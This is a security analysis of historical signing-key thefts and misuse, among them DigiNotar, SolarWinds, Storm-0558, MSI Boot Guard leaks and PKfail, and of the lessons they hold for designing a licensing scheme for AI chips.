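Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that a licensing scheme would cover, has had its own signing keys stolen. Cybersecurity Dive (2022) reported that Nvidia discovered an intruder in its network on 23 February 2022 and confirmed a week later that the intruder had taken employees' credentials and proprietary information. The hacking group Lapsus$ then leaked stolen files, including two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates. Within days, researchers found Nvidia signatures on remote-control programs and on Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*.

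Both certificates had expired years before the 2022 theft. According to NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2022), one was valid from September 2011 to September 2014 and the other from 27 July 2015 to 26 July 2018. New signatures made with either should have been useless, since a thief in 2022 can't get a genuine time stamp from before the certificates expired.

The stolen Nvidia certificates worked because Windows had an exception for old certificates. In 2016 Microsoft began requiring makers to submit all new kernel drivers to it for testing and signing. To keep older hardware working, it exempted some drivers, and Cisco Talos' *old certificate new signature* lists the three cases: computers upgraded from an earlier version of Windows, computers with secure boot turned off, and drivers whose certificates dated from before 29 July 2015. Nvidia's second certificate met that cutoff by two days. According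 to ITPro, Windows didn't require a time stamp for these old certificates and accepted them even if they had expired. Without a time stamp, it couldn't distinguish an old driver from a new one.

Microsoft did not close most of this gap until 2026. Waxman (2026) announced in *Advancing Windows driver security* that from April, up-to-date versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 would by default load only drivers that Microsoft had signed, plus an approved list of reputable older ones. Waxman gives key theft as one reason for the change. Under the old program, thousands of driver makers had to protect their own keys, and some failed to. All of the program's certificates had expired by then, but Windows still trusted them in some situations.

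Windows delays enforcing the new rule until it has monitored which drivers a computer loads for at least 100 hours of use and three restarts (two on servers). If it detects a driver that the rule would block, it lets the driver load and resets the count to zero, as Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* explains. Windows therefore never starts blocking old drivers on a computer that regularly uses one. This lets people keep using old printers, and presumably also lets malware keep using any old-style driver it was already loading when the update arrived.

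Old keys stay useful to criminals for years. One certificate in the Gen Digital study belonged to Shanghai Yulian, a Chinese security company. Its issuer revoked it in April 2011, but the researchers still came across files signed with it about 10,500 times over the following decade, with peaks in 2017 and 2020.

An expiry date on a licensing key would help only if chips had a clock that their owners couldn't set back. The licensor would also face the same pressure as Microsoft to make exceptions for customers with old equipment. Nvidia could easily have kept its signing keys from Lapsus$ by destroying each one when its certificate expired.

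### DigiNotar's locked keys

The obvious way to prevent theft is to keep keys in hardware they can't be copied from. At the end of 2016, an association of certificate authorities made this a minimum requirement for code-signing keys, but Kim and colleagues found that only one of the ten largest authorities had adopted the new rules in its own policies. By then, an intruder had already defeated such hardware without opening it, in a well-documented case.

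DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that issued certificates for websites and for many of the Dutch government's online services. Its signing keys were in an HSM, in a physically secured room, on a section of the network that the internet couldn't reach directly. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, the final report of the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructed what happened in the summer of 2011:

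- On 17 June an intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers, and from there worked through the office network.
- On 1 July the intruder reached the protected section by passing connections through other compromised machines, and got a remote view of the screens of the servers that issued certificates.
- On 2 July the intruder began trying to create certificates, and on 10 July succeeded.
- On 19 July DigiNotar noticed. It revoked the false certificates that it knew about, hired a security company, and by the end of the month believed that it had contained the problem.
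- On 28 August somebody posted a false certificate for Google's websites in public. DigiNotar had missed it.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. Each named a well-known website but contained the intruder's public key. Someone redirected web traffic in Iran to a fake Google site, probably by corrupting the directory that turns website names into network addresses. Browsers that reached it checked the false Google certificate, found a valid signature from a trusted authority, and showed no warning. Fox-IT counted 298,140 internet addresses that had connected this way, 95% of them in Iran, which it treated as a very rough estimate of the number of victims.

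As far as Fox-IT reported, no key ever left the HSM. An employee had to activate a key with a smart card, and after that the HSM would sign what the certificate server sent it. The intruder controlled that server. DigiNotar had no records of when employees had used the cards, but Fox-IT found that some of the servers had been automatically publishing revocation lists, a routine safety measure. The same keys sign those lists, so the keys must have been active already, and the intruder didn't need a card.

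The intruder took over all eight servers, but DigiNotar said that the smart card for one of them, which issued certificates for card payments in shops, had been in a vault throughout. Without an active key, the intruder could not have issued certificates from that server. Keeping the other servers' cards in a vault would have protected them in the same way.

The cleanup was harder than shutting the intruder out, because nobody could tell what DigiNotar had signed. The intruder controlled the servers that held the logs, and Fox-IT found evidence of tampering. The software may also have been able to give false certificates the same serial numbers as genuine ones, which would make it impossible to identify the false ones by number. The only safe response was to distrust every certificate from the affected authorities. Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and others withdrew trust from all of DigiNotar's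 certificates, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, and the company went bankrupt. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticizes DigiNotar for not promptly reporting the attack to its customers or the government.

A similar intruder at a licensor could sign years of licenses during a brief intrusion if chips used Petrie's firmware design, which allows licenses to be stockpiled. Five years of 6.6-day licenses for 10,000 chips would require 2.76 million signatures, which would take 16 days at two per second. Petrie's security blocks prevent stockpiling, but they need a key that is active all day, which is the condition DigiNotar's intruder exploited.

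### SolarWinds and the poisoned build

Unlike DigiNotar's intruder, who had to request signatures directly, the attackers who broke into the American software company SolarWinds got the company to request them.

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organizations use to monitor their networks. Attackers probably broke into the company in September 2019, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and an Orion update released that October contained harmless test code they had added. From February 2020 they inserted a backdoor, later named Sunburst. SolarWinds signed the infected versions and delivered them through its normal update process, as Krebs on Security (2021) reported. The backdoor became public in December 2020.

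They did it with a small program called Sunspot, which CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* takes apart in detail. Software companies build a product by running its source code, which people can read, through a compiler that turns it into a program that computers can run. Sunspot sat on a build server and checked once a second whether the compiler was at work. If it was, and the product was Orion, Sunspot did the following:

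1. It checked that one particular source file was the version that it expected, so that the change wouldn't cause an error and make a developer curious.
2. It saved a copy of that file and put a version with the backdoor in its place.
3. It waited for the compiler to finish.
4. It put the original file back and deleted the copy.

The attackers had also added instructions that suppressed compiler warnings about their code. The backdoor was in the source files only during the build, so a developer who inspected them before or after would have found nothing. SolarWinds staff had reason to think the finished program was their own, and the company signed it. An HSM would not have prevented this, because it would have signed the program too. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers seem to have installed further malware at only a few hundred of the customers who received the update.

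SolarWinds was the most consequential case of this kind, but a cruder one came a decade earlier. A virus called Induc, first seen in 2009, infected Delphi programmers' tools so that whatever they compiled contained the virus. Some of them then signed the infected programs. Kim and colleagues found variants of Induc on 93,016 computers, 180 of which had Delphi compilers, or about 517 infected computers for each one with a compiler.

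An attacker who did this to a chipmaker could get a backdoor into official firmware without a dishonest employee's help. Requiring several officials to approve each signature wouldn't catch the backdoor if they were all approving the output of one infected build server. They would have to build the firmware separately, on machines that don't share software or administrators, and sign only if the results matched. A license check in the chip's circuits could also be compromised, because chip designs pass through software on their way to the factory, and a public key swapped there would be permanent.

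### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nobody has yet run a licensing scheme for AI chips, but for a few weeks in 2021 Nvidia ran a somewhat similar scheme for graphics cards. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up cards meant for video games, and Nvidia wanted them to buy a separate product instead. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the company announced that the driver for its next card, the RTX 3060, would detect the calculations used to mine Ethereum, a popular cryptocurrency, and cut their speed by about half.

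The owner of a graphics card has full control of the computer it sits in, so Nvidia had to stop people from installing a modified driver to get around its limit on cryptocurrency mining. Nvidia told PC Gamer that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit (*Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*). According to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, the handshake amounted to signature checks on the driver and the firmware.

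The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February. By 16 March, German technology sites had found that installing driver version 470.05 removed the limit, which every earlier driver for the card had contained. Nvidia had just released the new driver to developers and to people who test early versions of Windows. It confirmed that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and took it down, but by then anyone could get a copy elsewhere. The cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had written and signed it. The driver had no expiry date, so Smith expected that miners could use it indefinitely.

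The damage was somewhat limited because the driver was for Windows, and large mining operations mostly use Linux. Some of Nvidia's other checks also still worked, including one on the width of the connection between the card and the computer. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* reported that people who wanted to run several cards at full speed had to plug each one directly into the motherboard and attach a dummy display connector, which ruled out the usual large racks. But Smith estimated that an unlocked card could earn about $5 a day, which was enough for many people to put up with the inconvenience.

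The case has limits as a precedent for chip licensing. Nvidia's driver slowed one kind of calculation to steer customers toward a different product, and nobody's national security depended on it. A regulator would presumably insist on more careful release procedures. The case is still relevant because Nvidia would probably have to build the licensing system, and its signed usage limit on a graphics chip failed within three weeks without anyone stealing a key or breaking into a network.

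Under Petrie's firmware design, the same mistake would let every chip that could install the faulty release escape licensing restrictions for as long as its owner declined to update. A chipmaker could limit the damage from such accidents by signing development firmware with a separate key that ordinary chips reject, but it would then have to make special chips for its developers.

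## Storm-0558 and a key accepted beyond its purpose

In the Stuxnet and Nvidia cases, the attackers signed software with keys meant for that purpose. In 2023 a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft key to sign a kind of message that Microsoft never meant it to sign, and Microsoft's mail servers accepted the forgeries. The group read email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments.

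The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the main account of the incident. The Board, a panel of US officials and private security experts, interviewed 20 organizations, with Microsoft's full cooperation, and concluded that the intrusion was preventable. It links the intruders, a group Microsoft named Storm-0558, to the Chinese government. Investigators have also connected the group to a 2011 breach of the security company RSA, in which intruders stole the secret keys used to generate login codes for tens of millions of people.

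### Login tokens and the two kinds of Microsoft key

When someone signs in to a website, an identity provider checks their password and issues a login token, a short message that identifies the user, the provider and the application the token is for. The provider signs the token with its signing key. The browser then presents the token so that the user doesn't have to type the password again. A mail server, for example, checks the token's signature with the provider's public key before it opens a mailbox. A chip would check the signature on its license in much the same way.

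Anyone with the provider's signing key can write a token containing a victim's email address, sign it, and open the mailbox without a password.

Microsoft runs two identity systems with separate signing keys. The consumer system, which is more than 20 years old, handles personal accounts such as Hotmail. The enterprise system, now called Entra ID, handles companies and governments. A consumer key should open only consumer mailboxes.

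Applications learn which public keys to trust from lists that Microsoft publishes. In *Compromised Microsoft Key*, the cloud security company Wiz compared archived copies of these lists and identified the stolen key as one whose certificate was valid from 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021. Microsoft didn't remove the key from the list until some time between 27 June and 5 July 2023. Applications evidently trusted any key on the list, so the expiry date had no effect for more than two years.

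### Why Microsoft never retired the key

Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. Key rotation, the regular replacement of signing keys, was automatic in the enterprise system, but staff did it by hand and infrequently in the consumer system. According to the Board, a manual rotation contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, and Microsoft then stopped rotating consumer keys. It planned to automate rotation in the consumer system but hadn't done so by 2023, and it had no alert for aging keys.

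The decision is understandable, because a failed rotation locks customers out immediately, while an old key causes no visible trouble until someone steals it. A licensor would feel the same pressure more strongly, since a botched key change could halt every AI chip in a data center.

By 2023 Microsoft had stopped signing tokens with the 2016 key, so leaving it on the list did little or nothing for honest users while allowing anyone who stole the key to forge tokens.

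### How business mailboxes came to accept it

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the second fault to a combined list of consumer and business keys, which Microsoft began publishing in September 2018 as a convenience for developers whose applications serve both groups. This was safe as long as each application also checked a key's scope, meaning what the key may sign for.

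Each key on the list was labeled with the identity system it belonged to. An application had to compare that label with the issuer named in the token and reject the token if they differed. Microsoft documented this requirement, but the code library it gave developers checked only whether the signature was mathematically valid. When Microsoft's own mail developers switched to the combined list in 2022, they assumed the library performed all the necessary checks. From then on, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, would accept a token for a business mailbox even if it was signed with a consumer key.

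If Storm-0558 took the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, the key presumably couldn't have opened business mailboxes until the following year. Developers who had never handled the key then gave it that access through a routine update. Microsoft doesn't know when the group noticed, and guesses that the group found out by trial and error.

A smaller flaw made it easier for the group to keep its access. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) describes how the group exchanged a forged token for a genuine mail token from Microsoft's server, and could then use that token to get another. Removing the key was therefore not enough, and Microsoft also had to clear stored data from other systems to invalidate every credential the group had derived from the key.

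### What each fault would have done alone

If the mail servers had checked the key's scope, Storm-0558 could have read only consumer mail. The breach would still have been serious, because the group got into 503 personal accounts, some of which belonged to current or former government employees. But the group would not have reached the work mailboxes at State, Commerce or any other organization.

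If nobody had stolen the key, the missing scope check would probably have done no harm. Microsoft's consumer system issues tokens for consumer accounts, so an ordinary user could not get one that named the Secretary of Commerce. To exploit the flaw without the key, an attacker would have had to take over the consumer signing system, as the intruder at DigiNotar took over its certificate servers.

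Together, the two faults let the group open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox. Retiring the key on time would have made the stolen copy useless against both consumer and business accounts.

The damage could also have gone well beyond email. Wiz concluded that the key could forge tokens for personal accounts on SharePoint, OneDrive, Teams and any customer's application with a "Login with Microsoft" button. Some of those applications may have accepted the key for business accounts too, since Microsoft had left the scope check to each developer. Microsoft told the Board that its logs showed misuse only in email. Wiz thought most of the other applications kept too few records for their owners to tell whether they had been attacked this way.

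### Why the State Department saw it first

The earliest access Microsoft found was in mid-May 2023, but its standard logs went back only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun earlier. On 15 June the State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to the department's mail. The next day they received several alerts from a custom rule called Big Yellow Taxi.

The rule used a log named MailItemsAccessed, which records access to the contents of mailboxes. State's staff had learned from three years of experience with suspicious access which applications normally read the department's mail, and how. The rule raised an alert when access departed from that pattern. It had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

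Microsoft could not easily notice the forged tokens because its identity system had never issued them and its mail servers had accepted them as valid. But using the tokens to steal email did leave traces. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later re-enacted the theft with its own tokens and judged that the intruders could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed log entries.

Few victims could have looked for those entries, because Microsoft supplied the log only with a premium license, which State had bought and Commerce hadn't. Commerce learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft first gave the department 21 June as the date the group took data, but later logs showed access on 6 June. Microsoft could start the extra logging for victims, but it couldn't recover entries it had never collected.

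After State's warning, Microsoft needed ten days to find the cause. It first assumed that malware on victims' devices was stealing genuine tokens, and on its advice Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting devices. Microsoft's analysts then found that the credentials in use on the mail servers did not match any tokens in its issuance logs. They suspected a stolen enterprise key, but on 26 June they discovered that the signatures came from the consumer key.

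Microsoft already had both sets of records. Had it compared them automatically, it might have caught the forgeries without help from a customer.

The group's choice of key helped the investigators. No Microsoft system signs business tokens with a consumer key, so every such token had to be a forgery, and Microsoft could search for all of them. Forgeries made with an enterprise key would have been much harder to tell from real tokens.

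The Board dates the removal of the stolen key to 24 June, two days before the date it gives for the discovery of the key's role, and doesn't explain the order. The remaining repairs took until 3 July. Storm-0558 almost immediately began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests it had no other working key.

By then the group had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. State eventually found 13 compromised accounts, including some belonging to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing. Other victims included the US ambassador to China and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department would write the rules under the Chip Security Act.

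### Microsoft's changing account of the theft

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how it had lost the key. They ranged from an insider copying it the day it was created to an adversary breaking the cryptography with a quantum computer.

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft announced that its technical investigation had concluded, and gave this explanation:

1. In April 2021 a consumer signing system crashed and saved a crash dump, a copy of the program's memory that engineers use to find out what went wrong.
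2. The system should have removed any keys from the dump, but a timing error left the signing key in.
3. Staff moved the dump out of the isolated production network and into a debugging environment on the corporate network, which has a connection to the internet. Microsoft's scans for stray keys missed it.
4. Storm-0558 later broke into the account of an engineer who had access to that environment.

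Microsoft called this the most probable explanation but admitted it had no logs of the theft, because it had not kept them long enough. By that account, the crash happened the month after Microsoft had planned to retire the key.

Soon after publishing its explanation, Microsoft realized that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board in November 2023 but did not correct the explanation publicly until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft had described the errors as "not material." The Board disagreed, because customers were relying on the explanation to judge whether Microsoft's cloud was safe.

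The correction also withdrew some details. The timing error had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether it could contain the key. Moving a dump out had been permitted in 2021 but was not necessarily standard practice. Microsoft still thought it most likely that operational mistakes had let the key leave and that the group had found it through an engineer's account.

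Storm-0558 did break into an engineer's account. Microsoft bought a networking company, Affirmed Networks, in 2020 and gave one of that company's engineers access to the corporate network from a device the group had already compromised. Between April and August 2021, the group used that access to look for documents about identity systems. However, no direct evidence connects this break-in to the key, and Microsoft relies on it as an explanation partly because it knows of no other intrusion by the group.

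How the group obtained the key is still unknown. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), its April progress report, still described the company's repairs as protection against methods "that we suspect" the group used. The Board considered a loss by unknown means much worse than an ordinary loss, since the owner can't tell whether the weakness has been fixed or whether the thief took other keys. A licensor in that position might replace a stolen licensing key and then lose the new one in the same way.

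### What the Board recommended and what Microsoft changed

The Board made 25 recommendations, several about signing keys. It found that each technical practice it proposed was already in use at one or more major cloud companies. Google, for instance, had redesigned its identity system after Chinese hackers attacked the company in 2009. Where possible, Google now records every credential it issues in a database and checks that record when someone presents the credential.

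The Board also wanted cloud companies to log all access to their signing keys, and to keep those logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. It wanted customers to get security logs such as MailItemsAccessed at no extra charge.

Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program, in November 2023. The table compares the Board's main recommendations on keys and tokens with what Microsoft reported in April 2025 and in its later summary of its November 2025 report. The confidential virtual machines in the second row keep their memory encrypted while they run. AMD's SEV-SNP is one technology that does this.

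| The Board's recommendation | Microsoft's practice before the intrusion | What Microsoft has reported since |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate keys automatically and often, for example monthly | Manual rotation of consumer keys, halted in 2021 | Automatic rotation for both systems, announced in September 2024 |
| Store keys in isolated systems | Too little protection for consumer keys, in the Board's judgment | Keys in HSMs; consumer signing in confidential virtual machines, along with about 95% of the machines that sign for Entra ID |
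| Use the same code everywhere to check tokens | Several different libraries, some with no scope check | Standard libraries check more than 94% of Entra ID tokens within Microsoft, up from 90% in April 2025 |
| Check tokens against a record of those issued | Accepted tokens that it had never issued | "High coverage for critical tokens," with no percentage |
| Limit each key's scope, for example to one customer | One key for all consumers and, through the flaw, for businesses too | Separate keys within "many key types" |

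Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the program's objectives as fully met, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. The program had 28 objectives in April 2025. *Securing our future* (2026), Microsoft's announcement of the report, puts the isolation of credentials between environments at 98.7%. Microsoft gave about 94% for April 2025, apparently on the same measure, and explained that the work closes off ways for an intruder in one environment to recreate tokens in another.

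These changes address the right faults, but the figures come from Microsoft. The Board recommended that CISA check and publish each year which practices the major cloud companies had adopted. The percentages are also hard to turn into a level of risk. If standard libraries check 94% of tokens, the other 6% could belong to minor internal tools or to something as important as email. In 2022, one application with an incomplete check was enough to expose every business mailbox.

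### Scope, retirement and records in a licensing scheme

Petrie's proposal to give each batch of chips its own licensing key works only if each chip rejects licenses signed with other batches' keys. A chipmaker might well prefer to put all 100 public keys for a million chips into a single firmware release, because one release is easier to maintain than 100. If the chips checked only that a signature matched some key on the list, a thief with any one of the private keys could license all million chips. Microsoft made essentially this mistake with its combined list.

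The simplest protection is to give each chip only the public keys it needs, so that security doesn't depend on a developer remembering to check a key's scope. If a chip needs several keys, perhaps one for ordinary licenses and another for short test licenses, it should store fixed limits beside each key, such as the type of message it may sign and the largest allowance it may grant. The code or circuit that checks signatures should enforce those limits every time. Before release, the chipmaker should also try each key on everything it must not unlock. This test would have exposed the flaw in Microsoft's mail servers. Microsoft could repair those servers within days because it ran them itself, but a check left out of the circuits of Petrie's security blocks could not be added during the life of the chip.

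The chip itself also has to enforce a key's retirement. Microsoft's key had an expiry date in its certificate and a planned retirement date, but neither stopped the servers from accepting it. A chip without a reliable clock can't enforce a date, but in Petrie's firmware design it could use the rising license numbers instead, accepting a given key only for, say, numbers 1 to 55. At 6.6 days per license, that is about a year of running time. A thief with the key could use up the numbers remaining on each chip, but the chip would then accept only the next key. The licensor would have to install the next public key in advance and let the two keys overlap for a while so that a failed changeover didn't stop any chips. Frequent changes would help, since staff who replace a key every few months are less likely to fear doing it.

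The licensor should also record every license it signs, so that it can recognize one it never issued. The record is useful only if someone compares it with the licenses that chips have accepted. Google's servers can look up a credential when it is used, but the Board notes that this method does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's tokens. An AI chip in someone else's building may have no connection to the licensor, so it would have to report its licenses afterward or keep them for an inspector to read.

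The State Department reported the intrusion because it was a victim. A data center running on forged licenses would have no such reason to report them. For a smuggled chip that never contacts the licensor, the record would help only if inspectors found the chip and could trust what they read from its memory.

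## Leaked firmware keys in machines already sold

Unlike Microsoft with its mail servers, a PC maker whose firmware key leaks has to repair machines it has already sold. In some of those machines, the root of trust is in fuses that nobody can reset.

### A permanent root and a replaceable one

Many PCs with Intel processors check their startup software in two stages. Intel Boot Guard checks the firmware, and the firmware then uses Secure Boot to check the programs it loads next, including the first part of Windows. (With capital letters, Secure Boot is a specific feature of UEFI, the standard that modern PC firmware follows.)

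Boot Guard relies on a fingerprint of the PC manufacturer's public key, a hash burned into fuses in the machine's chipset. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), a post by a firmware security company, describes the chain that hangs from it. Each time the machine starts:

1. Code that Intel has signed reads the manufacturer's public key from a file called the key manifest, and compares the key with the fingerprint in the fuses.
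2. It uses that key to check the signature on the key manifest, which also contains the hash of a second public key.
3. It uses the second key to check the boot policy manifest, which contains a hash of the first block of firmware.
4. If the block matches its hash, the processor runs it.

If only the second signing key leaks, the manufacturer could in principle sign a new key manifest naming a replacement, as long as the machine then refused the old manifest. If the first signing key leaks, the manufacturer can't replace it, because there is no higher key and the fuses can't change. The machine will accept firmware signed by a thief for as long as it is used.

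Secure Boot keeps its keys in memory that the firmware can rewrite. Microsoft (2025) describes a hierarchy of keys. At the top is the platform key, which normally belongs to the manufacturer and controls who may hold a key exchange key. Microsoft has a key exchange key on every Windows PC. Anyone with a key exchange key can change both the list of signers and programs allowed at startup and the list of those forbidden.

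A thief with the private half of the platform key can add their own key exchange key and approve any startup program. The manufacturer can replace the platform key with an update, which protects the machine from that thief once the owner installs it. But someone who can forge firmware that Boot Guard accepts can remove the Secure Boot checks from that firmware, whatever keys Secure Boot uses.

### The MSI leak

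In spring 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message broke into MSI, a Taiwanese maker of laptops and motherboards, and demanded $4 million. According to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*, the group said that MSI had decided not to pay, and began publishing what it had taken. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, a review of Binarly's research, list the signing keys in the 1.5-terabyte archive:

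- four Boot Guard keys, which affect 116 MSI devices
- 27 keys for signing firmware images, which affect 57 MSI products
- one Intel key, which affects 14 devices from several manufacturers

(Binarly's 2023 post gives 166 products for the Boot Guard keys. This looks like a slip, since press reports at the time also gave 116.)

MSI told customers to download firmware only from its official website. This could help them avoid malicious firmware, but it could not protect against an intruder who already controlled the computer. MSI could presumably replace the image-signing keys in later releases, but not the Boot Guard keys in machines already sold. New firmware for those machines still has to depend on the leaked keys, because the machines would reject anything else.

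Intel, which designed Boot Guard, couldn't reset the fuses either. It told Dark Reading that it was "actively investigating" (*Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years*). Binarly wrote that revoking such a key can take years or be impossible by design. Binarly also compared the firmware on MSI's website with earlier releases and concluded that the intruders had not planted malicious code there, so the danger was that someone might later use the leaked keys to sign malicious firmware.

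The Intel key could instead sign tokens that open a debugging mode through a USB port, which lets someone control the processor step by step. Binarly found the key on devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller makers, but thought it might be left over from versions never meant for sale. Early reports also named Supermicro as a victim of the leak, but the company told PC Gamer that, based on its current review, its products were not affected (*Intel Boot Guard private keys have reportedly leaked*).

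Boot Guard keys have also leaked twice without a ransomware attack. In October 2022, somebody published six gigabytes of firmware material for Lenovo machines on the code-sharing site GitHub, by mistake or on purpose. It contained five Boot Guard keys that affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In 2025, the Taiwanese manufacturer Clevo turned out to have included two Boot Guard keys in a firmware update package that anyone could download. Clevo makes laptops and firmware for other brands, and Matrosov and Pagani found the same keys used in 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices.

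Matrosov and Pagani also searched Binarly's firmware collection for leaked Boot Guard keys. The share of affected firmware peaked around 2023, but firmware released in 2025 still used keys from the earlier leaks. They attribute the continued use to the fused hash.

### PKfail

American Megatrends International (AMI) supplies firmware that PC manufacturers adapt for their own machines. The firmware came with a test platform key so that developers could try Secure Boot before the manufacturer had generated its own key. Many manufacturers shipped machines with the test key, although AMI had named its certificate "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK."

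In 2024 Binarly noticed that the private half of one of these test keys had leaked. Someone who apparently worked for a company that developed firmware for several brands had posted it on GitHub along with source code. A news report quoted in Schneier's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* dates the post to December 2022. The key was in an encrypted file, but the password had only four characters.

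To measure the problem for *PKfail*, Binarly extracted the platform key from each image in its collection of tens of thousands of firmware images, which the major manufacturers had released over about a decade. It then looked for signs of a test key, such as "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP" in the certificate. Finding the same key in products from unrelated companies was further evidence that a common supplier had generated it.

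More than 10% of the firmware images had an untrusted platform key, as did 8% of those from the most recent four years. The list of affected devices had almost 900 entries and involved 22 test keys. The oldest affected firmware dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024.

Some of these devices were in more danger than others. According to the report that Schneier quotes, more than 200 models had the leaked key. No one had found the private halves of the other keys in public, but AMI had shared its test keys with business partners, so an unknown number of people might have had copies.

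The warning in the certificate's name had no effect on the firmware. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), a notice from a US center that coordinates the reporting of security flaws, explains that UEFI checks only whether a key is in the machine's own database. The leaked key's certificate had expired in November 2021, about a year before the leak, but the machines still accepted it.

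Binarly also set up a website where anyone could submit firmware for checking. Pagani (2024) reports in *PKfail Two Months Later* that 791 of the 10,095 submitted images (7.8%) had a test key. (Pagani gives 8.5%, dividing by the number of safe images instead of the total.) People chose what to submit, so this was not a random sample, but the result is close to Binarly's own 8%. The affected equipment included medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. The key leaked on GitHub was the most common, appearing in 230 images.

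Another 61 images had a test key that Insyde, a competitor of AMI, had generated in 2011. Binarly had previously seen the key only in old products, but some of these images also contained the certificates that Microsoft issued in 2023. The manufacturers had prepared those machines for Microsoft's next generation of keys without replacing the test key that controlled them.

### How manufacturers came to share keys

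A PC's firmware passes through several companies. Intel or AMD provides sample code for its processors, a supplier such as AMI turns that code into a general product, a contract manufacturer may adapt it to a particular machine, and a brand such as Dell sells the PC. Each company can assume a later one will replace the sample keys.

The statements CERT/CC collected follow this pattern. AMI replied that it provides test keys for development, not production, and the notice lists AMI as unaffected. Phoenix Technologies, another firmware supplier, said that every independent supplier had at some time worked with a partner who failed to replace the test keys.

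Dell's XPS 8960 desktop mistakenly used AMI's test key, but Binarly found that other Dell product lines had a firmware module that replaced it with Dell's own keys.

Boot Guard keys spread in a similar way. When Binarly found a key from the 2022 leak on both Intel and Supermicro machines, it first suspected that Intel was generating keys for its customers. Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* offers the simpler explanation that Intel's sample code included private keys, which manufacturers could reuse across product lines. Binarly also asks why Intel's own servers would have used a sample key in production, which is hard to blame on a careless customer.

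AMD made a comparable mistake in its processors. Microcode is the set of low-level instructions that define how a processor carries out its work, and AMD's processors use a key to check that microcode updates are genuine. Google's security team found that AMD had used an example key published by NIST, the US government's standards agency. The researchers could therefore forge updates that the processors accepted.

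### How far manufacturers have fixed PKfail

Manufacturers could fix PKfail with new firmware because the platform key is replaceable. Supermicro told CERT/CC that its latest firmware versions no longer had the problem. Intel said it no longer supported the products on Binarly's list, so their owners probably can't expect a fix from Intel. Microsoft and its partners released a tool that can replace a test platform key directly.

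Matrosov and Pagani report that the share of affected devices rose steadily until Binarly's disclosure in July 2024 and then fell sharply. By May 2025 they had found no affected devices among that year's releases, and suggested that the problem might be gone for good. Their evidence supports this for new products, but it doesn't cover how many people have updated the machines they already owned, which nobody seems to have counted.

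Binarly found another "DO NOT TRUST" key on some Supermicro servers, where it approves firmware for the small separate computer that administrators use to manage the server remotely. The public half may be in memory that the factory can write only once, in which case an update could not remove it. Supermicro rejected the report because the private half had not leaked and the company said it guarded the key as carefully as its production keys. When Binarly checked again, the latest firmware still used the key.

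### Replacing Microsoft's 2011 certificates

A leak forces a manufacturer to change keys in a hurry. Microsoft, by contrast, has had years to replace its Secure Boot certificates, and most owners have no reason to resist the change. Every Windows PC since Windows 8 had carried the same Microsoft certificates, issued in 2011 and due to expire in 2026. Microsoft issued replacements in 2023 and began distributing them in 2024.

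| 2011 certificate | Expired in 2026 | What its key signs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June | Changes to the lists of allowed and forbidden startup software |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June | Other companies' startup programs and the firmware on add-in cards |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October | The program that starts Windows |

Microsoft could not do this alone, because a new key exchange key must be approved with the platform key, which normally belongs to the PC's manufacturer. Some machines also needed new firmware before they could accept the certificates. Nuno Costa, the Microsoft director in charge, said the work covered "millions of unique device configurations," according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026).

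A PC may not start if it receives a newly signed startup program before the matching certificate. Microsoft's *Secure Boot Certificate updates* explains that Windows installs the new startup program last, and that each step of the update must succeed before the next begins.

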